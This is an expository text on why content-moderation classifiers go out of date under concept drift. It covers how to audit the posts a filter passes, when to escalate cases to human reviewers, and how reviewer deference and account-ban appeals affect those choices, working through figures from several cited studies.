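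A policy change can make a classifier wrong about posts it used to get right. The test set in *Case as Judge* has 50,000 posts, and 10,000 of them change label under a new policy. A classifier that matched the old policy perfectly would be right about only 80% of the test set under the new one.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, explain the difference between a change in content and a change in the correct decision. If *x* is a comment and *y* is the moderator's decision, the comments and decisions together follow the distribution

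*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*).

Here *p*(*x*) is how often a comment like *x* appears, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely moderators are to make decision *y* about it. In virtual drift, only *p*(*x*) changes, for example when readers start to discuss a new politician. In real drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, for example when a newspaper decides to tolerate ruder comments.

After virtual drift, the old labels are still correct and the team only has to add new ones. Real drift makes some of the old labels wrong, and training on those will teach the classifier the wrong answer. The key emoji is real drift by this definition, because a key under the councillor's photo was harmless last year and is now a threat, even though the rule on threats has not changed.

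### Two shared lists

The Sentinel Project for Genocide Prevention and a partner launched Hatebase, an online database of hate terms, in 2013 in the hope of spotting early signs of violence. People could record a term with the region where it was used and the group it referred to, and report when they had heard it. Before the Rwandan genocide, radio stations repeatedly called Tutsis cockroaches, and an outsider reading a transcript might have taken the word literally. A human moderator in another country could make the same mistake, so local knowledge helps people as well as software.

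Hatebase closed in 2022. A service that still uses its last copy of the list has no terms that appeared after the closure, and nobody at the project is checking whether the old terms are still insults.

The second list is a database of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and other companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 to share it. A member that finds a propaganda video can add its fingerprint, and other members can choose to block copies. At first the database covered material related to the Islamic State group.

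In March 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The database couldn't have stopped the stream, because nobody can fingerprint a video before it exists. The attack also fell outside the database's original scope, which members later extended to a wider range of violent extremist content. In 2021 they announced plans to add links and documents such as attackers' manifestos. But someone still has to find the first copy of a new video before platforms can automatically block the others.

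### Old words with new meanings

Adding a word to a filter's word list works badly if most people still use the word innocently. "Snowflake" became a political insult, but it still appears in weather reports. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) set out to collect words like this, which have gained an insulting meaning but kept their harmless one.

They combined nine word collections, including Hatebase, into a pool of 21,263 entries. They kept words that had at least one insulting and one neutral meaning in the online dictionary Wiktionary, and that appeared at least four times each in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. These and a few other checks left 2,503 words. They then used a small language model to check whether each word's definitions included both an offensive and an inoffensive meaning, which cut the list to 522. Further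 filtering left 19 words with a total of 117 meanings, 44 of which were derogatory or hateful.

The researchers didn't show the model the words themselves at the definition stage. Language models are trained mostly on recent text, so they tend to treat a word people now use as an insult as if it had always been one.

A service can use a list like this to see which words it shouldn't block automatically. But the method can only find insulting meanings that Wiktionary already includes, so it would miss the key emoji until somebody wrote a dictionary entry for it.

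### Testing on newer content

Most tests of classifiers hide the effect of time because researchers shuffle their posts before dividing them into training and test sets. The classifier can then learn from a comment posted the day after one of the test comments. Justen and colleagues compared this method with a stricter test, using more than 250,000 comments submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had checked every comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%.

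The researchers trained one classifier on comments posted before the test period and tested it on each of the following eight months. They trained a second on the same number of comments spread across the whole 20 months, excluding the test comments.

| F1 | November 2019 | February 2020 | March 2020 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on older comments only | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
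| Trained on comments from the whole period | 0.693 | 0.636 | 0.642 | 0.572 |

The first classifier's score dropped sharply in March, when the COVID-19 pandemic dominated the news. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments from March and April. It hadn't appeared before the test period, so the classifier couldn't have learned anything about it.

However, the second classifier also got worse, even though it had learned from some pandemic comments, so the June comments may have been harder to judge. The gap between the two classifiers, which grew from 0.04 to 0.10, is therefore a better measure of how much old training data hurts performance than the full fall of 0.18. It may slightly understate the effect, because only about a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months.

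Justen and colleagues also divided the data into five four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 on comments written after the training block, but by little or nothing on earlier ones. Justen and colleagues suggest that news builds on older stories, so recent comments still contain plenty of old vocabulary.

These classifiers relied on counts of words and word pairs, so new words were especially damaging to their accuracy. More capable models can lose accuracy too. Justen and colleagues cite a study in which Florio and others trained a BERT model, an early kind of language model, on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017. Over six months of tweets from late 2018 and early 2019, its F1 fell by 0.227.

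### Do newer language models have the same problem?

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o performed best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022. The researchers conclude that the models don't cope well with changes in hate speech over time.

The published scores don't support that conclusion very well, because the share of hateful posts also changed. One weak model found no hateful posts in any year. If it labelled everything harmless, its other scores imply that about 50% of posts were hateful in 2017 and 29% in 2022. Like precision, F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, so GPT-4o's F1 would have dropped to about 0.63 even if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels.

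Working backwards from the scores gives the share of hateful posts each model found. GPT-4o found about 81% of those from both 2017 and 2022, although the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31% to 36%. mT0-large, which the researchers use to illustrate the decline, found about 49% in both years. GPT-4o's training data ran until October 2023, after all of these posts were written.

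In a second experiment, which tested new words directly, the researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", without changing the meaning. GPT-4o changed its answer about whether the sentence was hateful 9.4% of the time, and six of the 20 models did so more than 10% of the time. Perspective changed its answer only 2.9% of the time and had the highest F1 on these sentences, so a newer or larger model isn't always more consistent. Language models can also react to small rewordings that involve no new vocabulary, so newness may not explain all of these changes.

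How well models did on standard hate speech tests didn't predict how well they did on the Reddit posts. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from −0.28 to −0.15, depending on the standard test. With so few models, these figures are compatible with no relationship, but they give little reason to choose a filter by its score on an old test.

### Unfamiliar sources and missing categories

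Mo and colleagues tested filters for chatbots on content from unfamiliar sources. They combined nine datasets, relabelled everything under the same 15 categories, and kept two of the datasets out of training. Using the same categories was a good decision, since a filter could otherwise fail on those two datasets just because they defined harm differently from the training data.

The table shows the results for four filters that the researchers had trained on the other seven datasets.

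| | F1 on unsafe content, familiar sources | F1 on unsafe content, new sources | Accuracy, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 0.91 | 0.46 | 83% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.91 | 0.37 | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 85% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.91 | 0.66 | 84% |

A lower share of unsafe content again explains only part of the fall in F1. Together, the scores imply that Qwen3Guard 8B found at least 84% of the unsafe conversations from familiar sources and at most about 35% of those from new ones. Its accuracy on the new sources is still fairly high because most of those conversations were safe.

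The two new sources were unfamiliar to the filters but not recent. One is the dataset OpenAI released with its 2022 classifier. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover rapidly emerging threats, so it shows how badly a filter can do on unfamiliar conversations but not how quickly the filter goes out of date.

*ProGuard* (2025) comes closer to testing a missing category. The researchers randomly removed half the categories from each list, then asked models whether an unsafe item belonged to one of the remaining categories or to none of them. The models also had to describe any risk that wasn't on the list. Most struggled to recognise when an item fell outside the list. The researchers' own model did much better after training for this task, but they still describe it as highly challenging.

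A filter that could label an item "harmful, but not in any listed category" would show the policy team where to look for gaps in its list. If the filter instead assigns the item to the nearest category, the team may not notice that a category is missing. If it labels the item safe, perhaps nobody will look at it.

Developers can neglect even a category on the list. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that filters worked much better on some categories than on others, which it takes as a sign that developers had given too little attention to some risks. The filters also had much higher precision than recall.

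### Old rules that block too much

A filter can also keep enforcing a rule that no longer makes sense. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said it would keep reviewing banned accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, partly to make sure it wasn't enforcing policies that no longer exist. A ban can easily outlast its policy, because deleting a rule doesn't lift the bans staff made under it.

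The key emoji could cause the same problem. Suppose 10,000 comments a month contain it, and the service blocks them all. At the height of the campaign against the councillor, 500 of those comments are threats, so 95% of the blocks are wrong. By autumn the campaign is over and only five are threats, so 99.95% of the blocks are wrong. Most of the wrongly blocked comments are from estate agents and people with new flats.

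A fingerprint can identify a video of an execution, but it can't show whether the person who uploaded it is a recruiter or a lawyer collecting evidence. When services share lists of fingerprints, a mistaken removal can be repeated across many of them at once. In 2020, human rights groups wrote to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism with concerns about the removal of evidence of war crimes.

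Harmful content that the filter misses is much harder to find than overblocking, which someone can spot by reading 200 recent blocks for the key emoji and seeing that nearly all are about houses.

### Why the filter's log looks normal

Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful posts on the topics it covers and 10% on a new topic. If the new topic's share of harmful posts is *s*, the filter's overall recall is

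0.95 × (1 − *s*) + 0.10 × *s* = 0.95 − 0.85*s*.

In the table, the number of harmful posts on the old topics stays the same while the new topic grows from 5% to 20% of the total.

| Posts per month | New topic is 5% | New topic is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts on old topics | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Harmful posts on the new topic | 400 | 1,900 |
| Caught | 7,260 | 7,410 |
| Missed | 740 | 2,090 |
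| Actual recall | 90.8% | 78% |
| Recall on the old test set | 95% | 95% |

The number of missed posts has nearly tripled, but a manager who checked the filter's test score and log would see no sign of it. The filter still scores 95% on the old test set because that set contains only old topics. The log, which records what the filter flagged, shows a 2% rise in the number of harmful posts caught.

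Reading the flagged posts more carefully wouldn't solve this, because it measures only precision, which might not change. A careful reader might notice that flagged posts on the new topic had risen from 40 to 190 a month, but these would be under 3% of the correct flags. Nobody could tell from the flags alone that the filter had missed another 1,710.

A log of the posts that passed and their scores doesn't show which harmful posts the filter missed either, because a threat and a holiday photo can both score 0.03. The log could be identical whether the service missed 2,000 harmful posts or none, so somebody has to look at posts that the filter passed to find out.

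### Auditing what the filter passed

The simplest way to find the gap is to have people label a random sample of the posts the filter passed. The sample has to be drawn without using the filter's scores, or it could miss the same posts that active learning misses.

Suppose the service checks 3,000 random posts that passed the filter and finds no violations. If a share *p* of all passed posts were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the service can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of passed posts are harmful. In general, finding no violations in *n* random posts gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the harmful share, at the same confidence.

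If up to 0.1% of the ten million posts a filter lets through are harmful, it could have missed as many as 10,000. If it caught 7,410 harmful posts in the same period, its recall could be as low as 43%.

In the worked example, a service that passed ten million posts in the month would have missed 2,090 harmful ones, or about 0.02%. An audit of 3,000 posts would have a 53% chance of finding none of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the service would need to check about 14,300 posts. One harmful post might be enough for an alert reviewer to discover the new topic, but it would give only a very rough idea of how common it was.

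A service can find more missed violations per post reviewed by sampling more heavily where it suspects a problem. Suppose half the missed posts are comments under local politicians' photos, and such comments make up 1% of everything the filter passed. Then 3,000 random comments from that group would contain about 31 violations, as many as the service would expect in 150,000 posts from the whole site. But this works only if somebody has guessed where to look, so the service also needs some samples from everywhere else.

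Li and colleagues collected videos by searching for keywords based on their list of harm categories and by browsing random videos in the apps' feeds. The keyword search was efficient for finding known kinds of harm, and browsing gave them a chance to find harmful content they hadn't thought to search for.

The audit form also needs an option such as "seems harmful but no rule covers it". If reviewers can choose only between the existing categories and "no violation", they will probably put the key emoji under "no violation", and the audit will miss the gap. An AI model that does the labelling needs this option too, although the *ProGuard* results suggest that many models would use it badly.

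### From a report to a working fix

User reports may reveal a new kind of harm before an audit does. The councillor will probably report the key emojis herself. But a reviewer who follows the written rules will find no threat in a picture of a key and close the report. Reports about the Instagram video of the child bride failed in the same way. A service can learn from rejected reports if somebody looks for groups of similar ones. However, few people will report harm in a private group whose members all approve of it, so reports can't replace audits.

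Once somebody notices the new content, the policy team has to decide whether to forbid it. For the key emoji, the team could ban hints that someone knows where a person lives, including hints made with symbols. Unlike a rule about keys, that ban would still apply if users later switched to a house emoji.

Annotators then label new examples under the revised rule. These examples need to include harmless keys as well as threatening ones, or the classifier will learn to treat all keys as harmful. Annotators also need to find old examples whose labels are wrong under the revised rule. Justen and colleagues mention a simpler approach of retraining regularly on recent data and dropping the oldest. This removes outdated labels, but it could also remove the only examples of a rare kind of harm that still occurs.

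The retest should include both new and old content, because training a model on a new problem can make it worse at old ones. Mo and colleagues added five groups of harms to a filter one after another, training it only on the latest group each time, and it got worse at identifying the kind of harm. They got better results from a separate small model for each group and a router model that selects which of them should check a conversation. To add a new group, they trained one more small model and updated the router with 20% of the data from all the groups. This is less work than retraining everything, but it still requires labelled examples of the new harm.

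Finally, the service should add recent posts to its permanent test set. Otherwise, the repaired filter will get the same 95% as before, and the test still won't show whether the repair worked.

### How much time does a policy-reading model save?

*CoPE* presents policy-reading models as a way for policy teams to keep up with change, since the teams can edit the written policy instead of collecting new training data and retraining a classifier. Its two lead developers work for Zentropi, the company behind the model, so they have an interest in that conclusion. They tested the model only on the seven subjects covered in its training, so the results don't show how well it would apply a rule on a new subject.

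The system in *Case as Judge* decides each new post by a vote among similar past cases, so the team can apply a new policy by editing the collection of cases, without retraining or rewriting instructions. Training the part that describes each post for the similarity search took 100,000 labelled posts, but that part stays the same when the policy changes. The team still has to find the cases that a new policy affects and correct their labels.

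A model may also fail to follow the new rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image filters on the same pictures under different policies, some of which allowed a picture that others forbade. Existing models often identified risky images but didn't reliably apply the changed policy. A compact model trained on examples near the boundary of each rule did better. A service that can change its policy text in minutes therefore still has to test whether the model follows the new text.

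The time saved also depends on how long the other steps take. Suppose a service with an ordinary classifier needs 40 days to notice the key emoji, five to agree on a rule, 20 to label examples and retrain, and five to test the result. A policy-reading model would remove the 20 days of labelling and retraining, cutting the total from 70 days to 50. The service could save just as much time with its old classifier by noticing the problem after 20 days instead of 40.

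## Which cases should go to a human?

The service in the opening example sent any comment that scored between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator. Those limits were arbitrary. A service can calculate better ones if it can estimate how much harm a wrong decision does, how much a review costs and how often its reviewers make mistakes.

### When a review is worth paying for

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier's decision about a post is wrong, and *h* the probability that a human reviewer would get it wrong. A wrong decision costs *c*_mis and a review costs *c*_rev. If the service accepts the classifier's decision, its expected cost is *p* × *c*_mis. If it escalates, it pays for the review and still risks a human mistake, so its expected cost is *c*_rev + *h* × *c*_mis. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

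*p* > *h* + *c*_rev ÷ *c*_mis.

With a review cost of 2, an error cost of 10 and reviewers who are wrong 8% of the time, the service should escalate when *p* is above 0.28. The comment "Hope you've got good locks" scored 0.64. If that score is a reliable probability, removing the comment automatically has a 36% chance of being wrong, for an expected cost of 3.6. Sending it to a moderator has an expected cost of 2.8, including the risk of reviewer error, so the service should escalate it, along with any other comment that scores between 0.28 and 0.72.

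The limits for escalation depend on how serious a mistake would be. If a wrong decision about an explicit death threat carries a loss of 100, the service should escalate when *p* is above 0.10. For a mildly rude joke, where the loss might be 5, *p* has to be above 0.48. A queue that puts the least certain decisions first would wrongly rank the joke above the threat.

The value of *h* should be the reviewers' error rate on the cases they actually receive, which are often the hardest ones. If they are wrong about 30% of those, the limit in the first example rises to 0.5 and escalation never pays. (A yes-or-no classifier that is wrong more than half the time would do better to reverse its answer.)

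When a model is unsure of an answer, a person may not know it either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, questions that tested knowledge, reading of long texts and detection of deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 28.4% of the time. These people were crowd workers, and some of the questions were extremely difficult, so moderators applying rules they know should do better.

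Reviewers' time is also limited. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* simulated a system in which AI picks out tweets for people to review. About 1,000 moderators were enough to prevent a large share of engagement with hateful tweets in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many. Harmful posts may stay up while they wait in a long queue. If waiting raises the effective penalty for a review from 2 to 3, the limit rises to 0.38, and the comment about locks no longer qualifies. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) therefore treats escalation as two decisions: whether to put a post in the queue, and which post a free reviewer should see next.

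### Confident and wrong

The rule depends on *p*, which usually comes from the classifier itself. Suppose the classifier gives a key emoji under the councillor's photo a score of 0.03. Under the rule, the expected cost of leaving it up is then 0.3, well below the 2.8 for a review. But if 60% of these comments are threats, the expected cost is actually 6, more than twice that of a review.

Checking the scores against human labels may not reveal this. Suppose 10,000 comments score 0.03 and 300 of them are harmful, exactly as the score predicts. If 240 of those 300 are among the 400 key emojis posted under her photos, the score is accurate on average but far too low for the key emojis, 60% of which are harmful. Subtle harm can cause the same problem if a classifier has learned to treat polite wording as safe.

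Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. They tried several ways of using confidence to choose between the model's answer and the human one, but accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing correctly every time would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%.

Random audits can find some of the mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Once moderators know about one, they can set rules for when to distrust the model, an approach that *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studied. For example, they could send every key emoji under a politician's photo to a person, whatever its score.

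*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, which learns from each human decision and applies the correction to similar cases. It also asks people about some cases whose answers would help it learn, even when the model is confident. In tests on language, images, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human decisions than the methods the researchers compared it with. It also guarantees an error rate below a chosen limit, but only if new cases come from the same mix as old ones and the human is always right. The first assumption fails when new slang appears, and the second fails when moderators disagree about the comment on locks.

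### Predicting a language model's mistakes

A service can also train a second, much simpler model to predict when the first one is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for nine language models in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Most of them work for Zefr, the company behind the earlier comparison of AI and human reviewers on videos.

Their predictor combines three kinds of signal. The first is how the language model divides probability among its possible answers, for instance the gap between the two most likely ones. The second is the confidence the model reports when prompted. The third comes from letting the model answer "inconclusive" and specify whether the evidence or the policy definition was the problem. This signal can also determine who gets the case. A senior reviewer could look up the stranger's other comments, while the policy team would need to decide what a key emoji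 means.

The researchers tested the predictor on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and Zefr's 1,500 videos. They compared it with three simpler methods, each using one measure of the answer probabilities, and with a baseline of trusting every decision. For GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's texts, the predictor had a 93% chance of ranking a correct decision above a wrong one, compared with 84% for the best single measure. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making that confidence more reliable, so the researchers left those results out.

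The reported savings are large, but the cost formula exaggerates them. When a reviewer catches an error, the service pays for the review and avoids the cost of the error. The formula correctly leaves that error out of the total but then also subtracts its cost, so it counts the benefit twice. The table corrects this for GPT-4o-mini on OpenAI's texts, using counts implied by the published scores. The model made 900 decisions, 150 of them wrong. In the last column, a missed error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the ratio the researchers used.

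| | Sent to a person | Errors caught | Published cost | Corrected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every decision | 0 | 0 | $127 | 150 |
| Best single measure | 331 | 117 | $132 | 245 |
| Combined predictor | 148 | 105 | $38 | 140 |

The predictor is clearly better than the single measure, but it lowers the cost by only about 7% compared with trusting the model every time, even if reviewers make no mistakes. If they are wrong 8% of the time, the cost rises to 152 and the saving disappears.

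This is mostly because reviews are so expensive in the researchers' example. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, and reviewers are wrong 8% of the time, the same 148 escalations bring the cost down to 86, compared with 126 for the single measure. A predictor like this is worth having where mistakes are serious, as with threats, but may not be where a mistake means an ad next to the wrong video.

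The predictor also didn't help every model. On the videos, it was no cheaper than the best single measure for Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.2 11B, even by the published formula. For Qwen3-32B, the published cost was $47, compared with $42 for trusting every decision. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the published cost fell, but the predictor was worse than a single measure at ranking correct decisions above wrong ones (68% compared with 75%). Each video test contained only 45 errors, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

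### Reviewers who see the verdict first

A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict may simply accept it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers, who labelled themes such as vaccine hesitancy in excerpts from community discussions. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by a language model.

The model's suggestions didn't save time. On the main set of discussions, people working alone took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those given suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. People given suggestions felt more confident, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers tested the model against those labels, its measured performance rose significantly. A platform that shows moderators its classifier's labels and then counts their decisions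 as the correct answers could inflate the classifier's measured accuracy in the same way.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, some people saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which is too small to rule out chance. The purpose of escalation is to catch the model's wrong answers, but the suggestions did little to help people do that and mostly helped them adopt correct ones.

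Deference also changes the escalation rule. Suppose a moderator accepts the verdict without checking it in a share *d* of cases and judges the rest independently. Her error rate is then *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *h*, and escalation is worthwhile only when

*p* > *h* + (*c*_rev ÷ *c*_mis) ÷ (1 − *d*).

If she defers to the classifier 40% of the time, the limit in the first example rises from 0.28 to 0.41, and reviewing the comment about locks is no longer worthwhile. On comments like this one, which the classifier gets right 64% of the time, she would agree with it in 77% of cases instead of 62%. Her manager might take the higher agreement as evidence that the classifier was good.

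However, good advice can make people fairer. In *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 50 people judged disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Those who worked alone tended to favour the more powerful side in several situations. The others saw suggestions that were labelled as AI advice but that the researchers had prepared from human moderators' judgements. The suggestions reduced most of the biases but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers deliberately used good suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show what bad AI advice would do.

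A simple precaution is to hide the classifier's verdict until the moderator has recorded her own decision. She can then see the verdict and change her mind, and the service can use her first answer to test the classifier.

### Easy cases and hard cases

All these calculations assume there is a right answer. Tao Huang's *Content Moderation by LLM* (2024) argues that this is true only of easy cases, where the rules give a clear answer and users mainly want an accurate, fast and open decision. Hard cases involve complicated facts, vague rules, several competing rules or a rule whose wording conflicts with its purpose. Huang notes that 26 of the 43 free speech cases the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years had at least one dissent. If judges with months to consider a case can't agree, he sees little point in scoring a moderator's answer as right or wrong. In hard cases, he would judge the platform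 on whether it gives good reasons and lets the people affected take part.

This is a good argument for giving users a hearing, but somebody first has to sort the cases, and the sorting can be wrong. If the service treats a hard case as easy, the user gets a quick answer with no hearing, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

Huang suggests having a person and a language model judge the same post and treating disagreement as a sign that the post is hard. This requires a human decision on every post it sorts, so a large platform could use it only on a sample. Koshy and colleagues built a system that avoids this requirement by predicting disagreement, and moderators who tried it felt more confident about difficult decisions. But predictions based on past logs won't help much with a symbol that nobody has argued about yet.

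He also suggests using the model's confidence, which brings back the problem of the key emoji. To save money, he would let platforms run this check only on posts that users have appealed or that an older classifier has marked as uncertain. The older classifier's confident mistakes would then go unchecked unless a user appealed.

Some cases are hard only until somebody looks up the facts. Most moderators would probably find the remark about locks fairly easy to judge if they could see the stranger's eleven other comments. But the sorter has to decide whether a case deserves that search before anyone has done it. So accuracy matters for hard cases too, at least in establishing what happened.

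### What users think of the decision-maker

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites research in which users considered decisions by human moderators, such as expert juries, more legitimate than decisions by AI. But an expert jury has more time and knowledge than a contractor with a long queue, so users might not consider the contractor's decisions more legitimate than an AI's.

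The type of task also matters. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, found that people judged humans and algorithms similarly on mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They associated algorithms with efficiency and objectivity, and valued humans for their authority. The review also warns that studies define trust inconsistently and that data on perceived fairness comes almost entirely from Western democracies.

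Giving users reasons may matter more than who writes them. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a study in which explanations for removed posts helped guide users' later behaviour, with no significant difference between explanations from people and from bots. A service could therefore automate some of what Huang wants for hard cases. These studies don't help a service estimate *h*, because users who trust a human decision more could still be wrong about its accuracy.

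### Appeals over disabled accounts

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 4, 2026) was the Oversight Board's first decision about a permanent ban. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after its owner posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how long it took. It called the threats clear and credible, which would make this an easy case in Huang's terms. Yet Meta reviewed the pictures only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The first time they passed on her complaint, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It identified the threats only after a second review.

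More than 750 people sent the Oversight Board comments that met its submission terms. Many were users who said Meta had banned them wrongly or without a clear reason, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board acknowledges that the comments are anecdotal, and they come from people with a reason to complain. In a separate Board article, *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, one member described users who were "desperate to find a human being" to listen to them.

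Because this was a pilot case, the Board issued guiding principles for the industry and no formal recommendations to Meta. On appeals and explanations, it wants platforms to:

- let users explain in writing why the ban is wrong, perhaps with labels such as "it's satire"
- avoid running the same decision through the same automated process again
- give priority to human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation leads to a ban
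- tell users what part automation played in the decision.

The first of these would give the reviewer, human or AI, information that the original classifier didn't have. The third depends on how a platform identifies edge cases. Many of the commenters said Meta had banned them over child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. If the classifier was confident about those accounts, a platform that chose edge cases by the classifier's score would never send them to a person.

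An appeal is evidence that a ban may be wrong, and the classifier's score doesn't include it. Suppose 2% of bans are wrong, and 80% of wrongly banned users appeal, compared with 10% of the others. Then 14% of appeals come from people who should get their accounts back. If a wrong decision about an account costs 200, a review costs 2 and reviewers are wrong 8% of the time, a case should go to a human when the chance that the ban is wrong is above 9%. The 14% is above that limit, so on these figures a person should review every appeal against a ban, including those where the classifier was almost certain.
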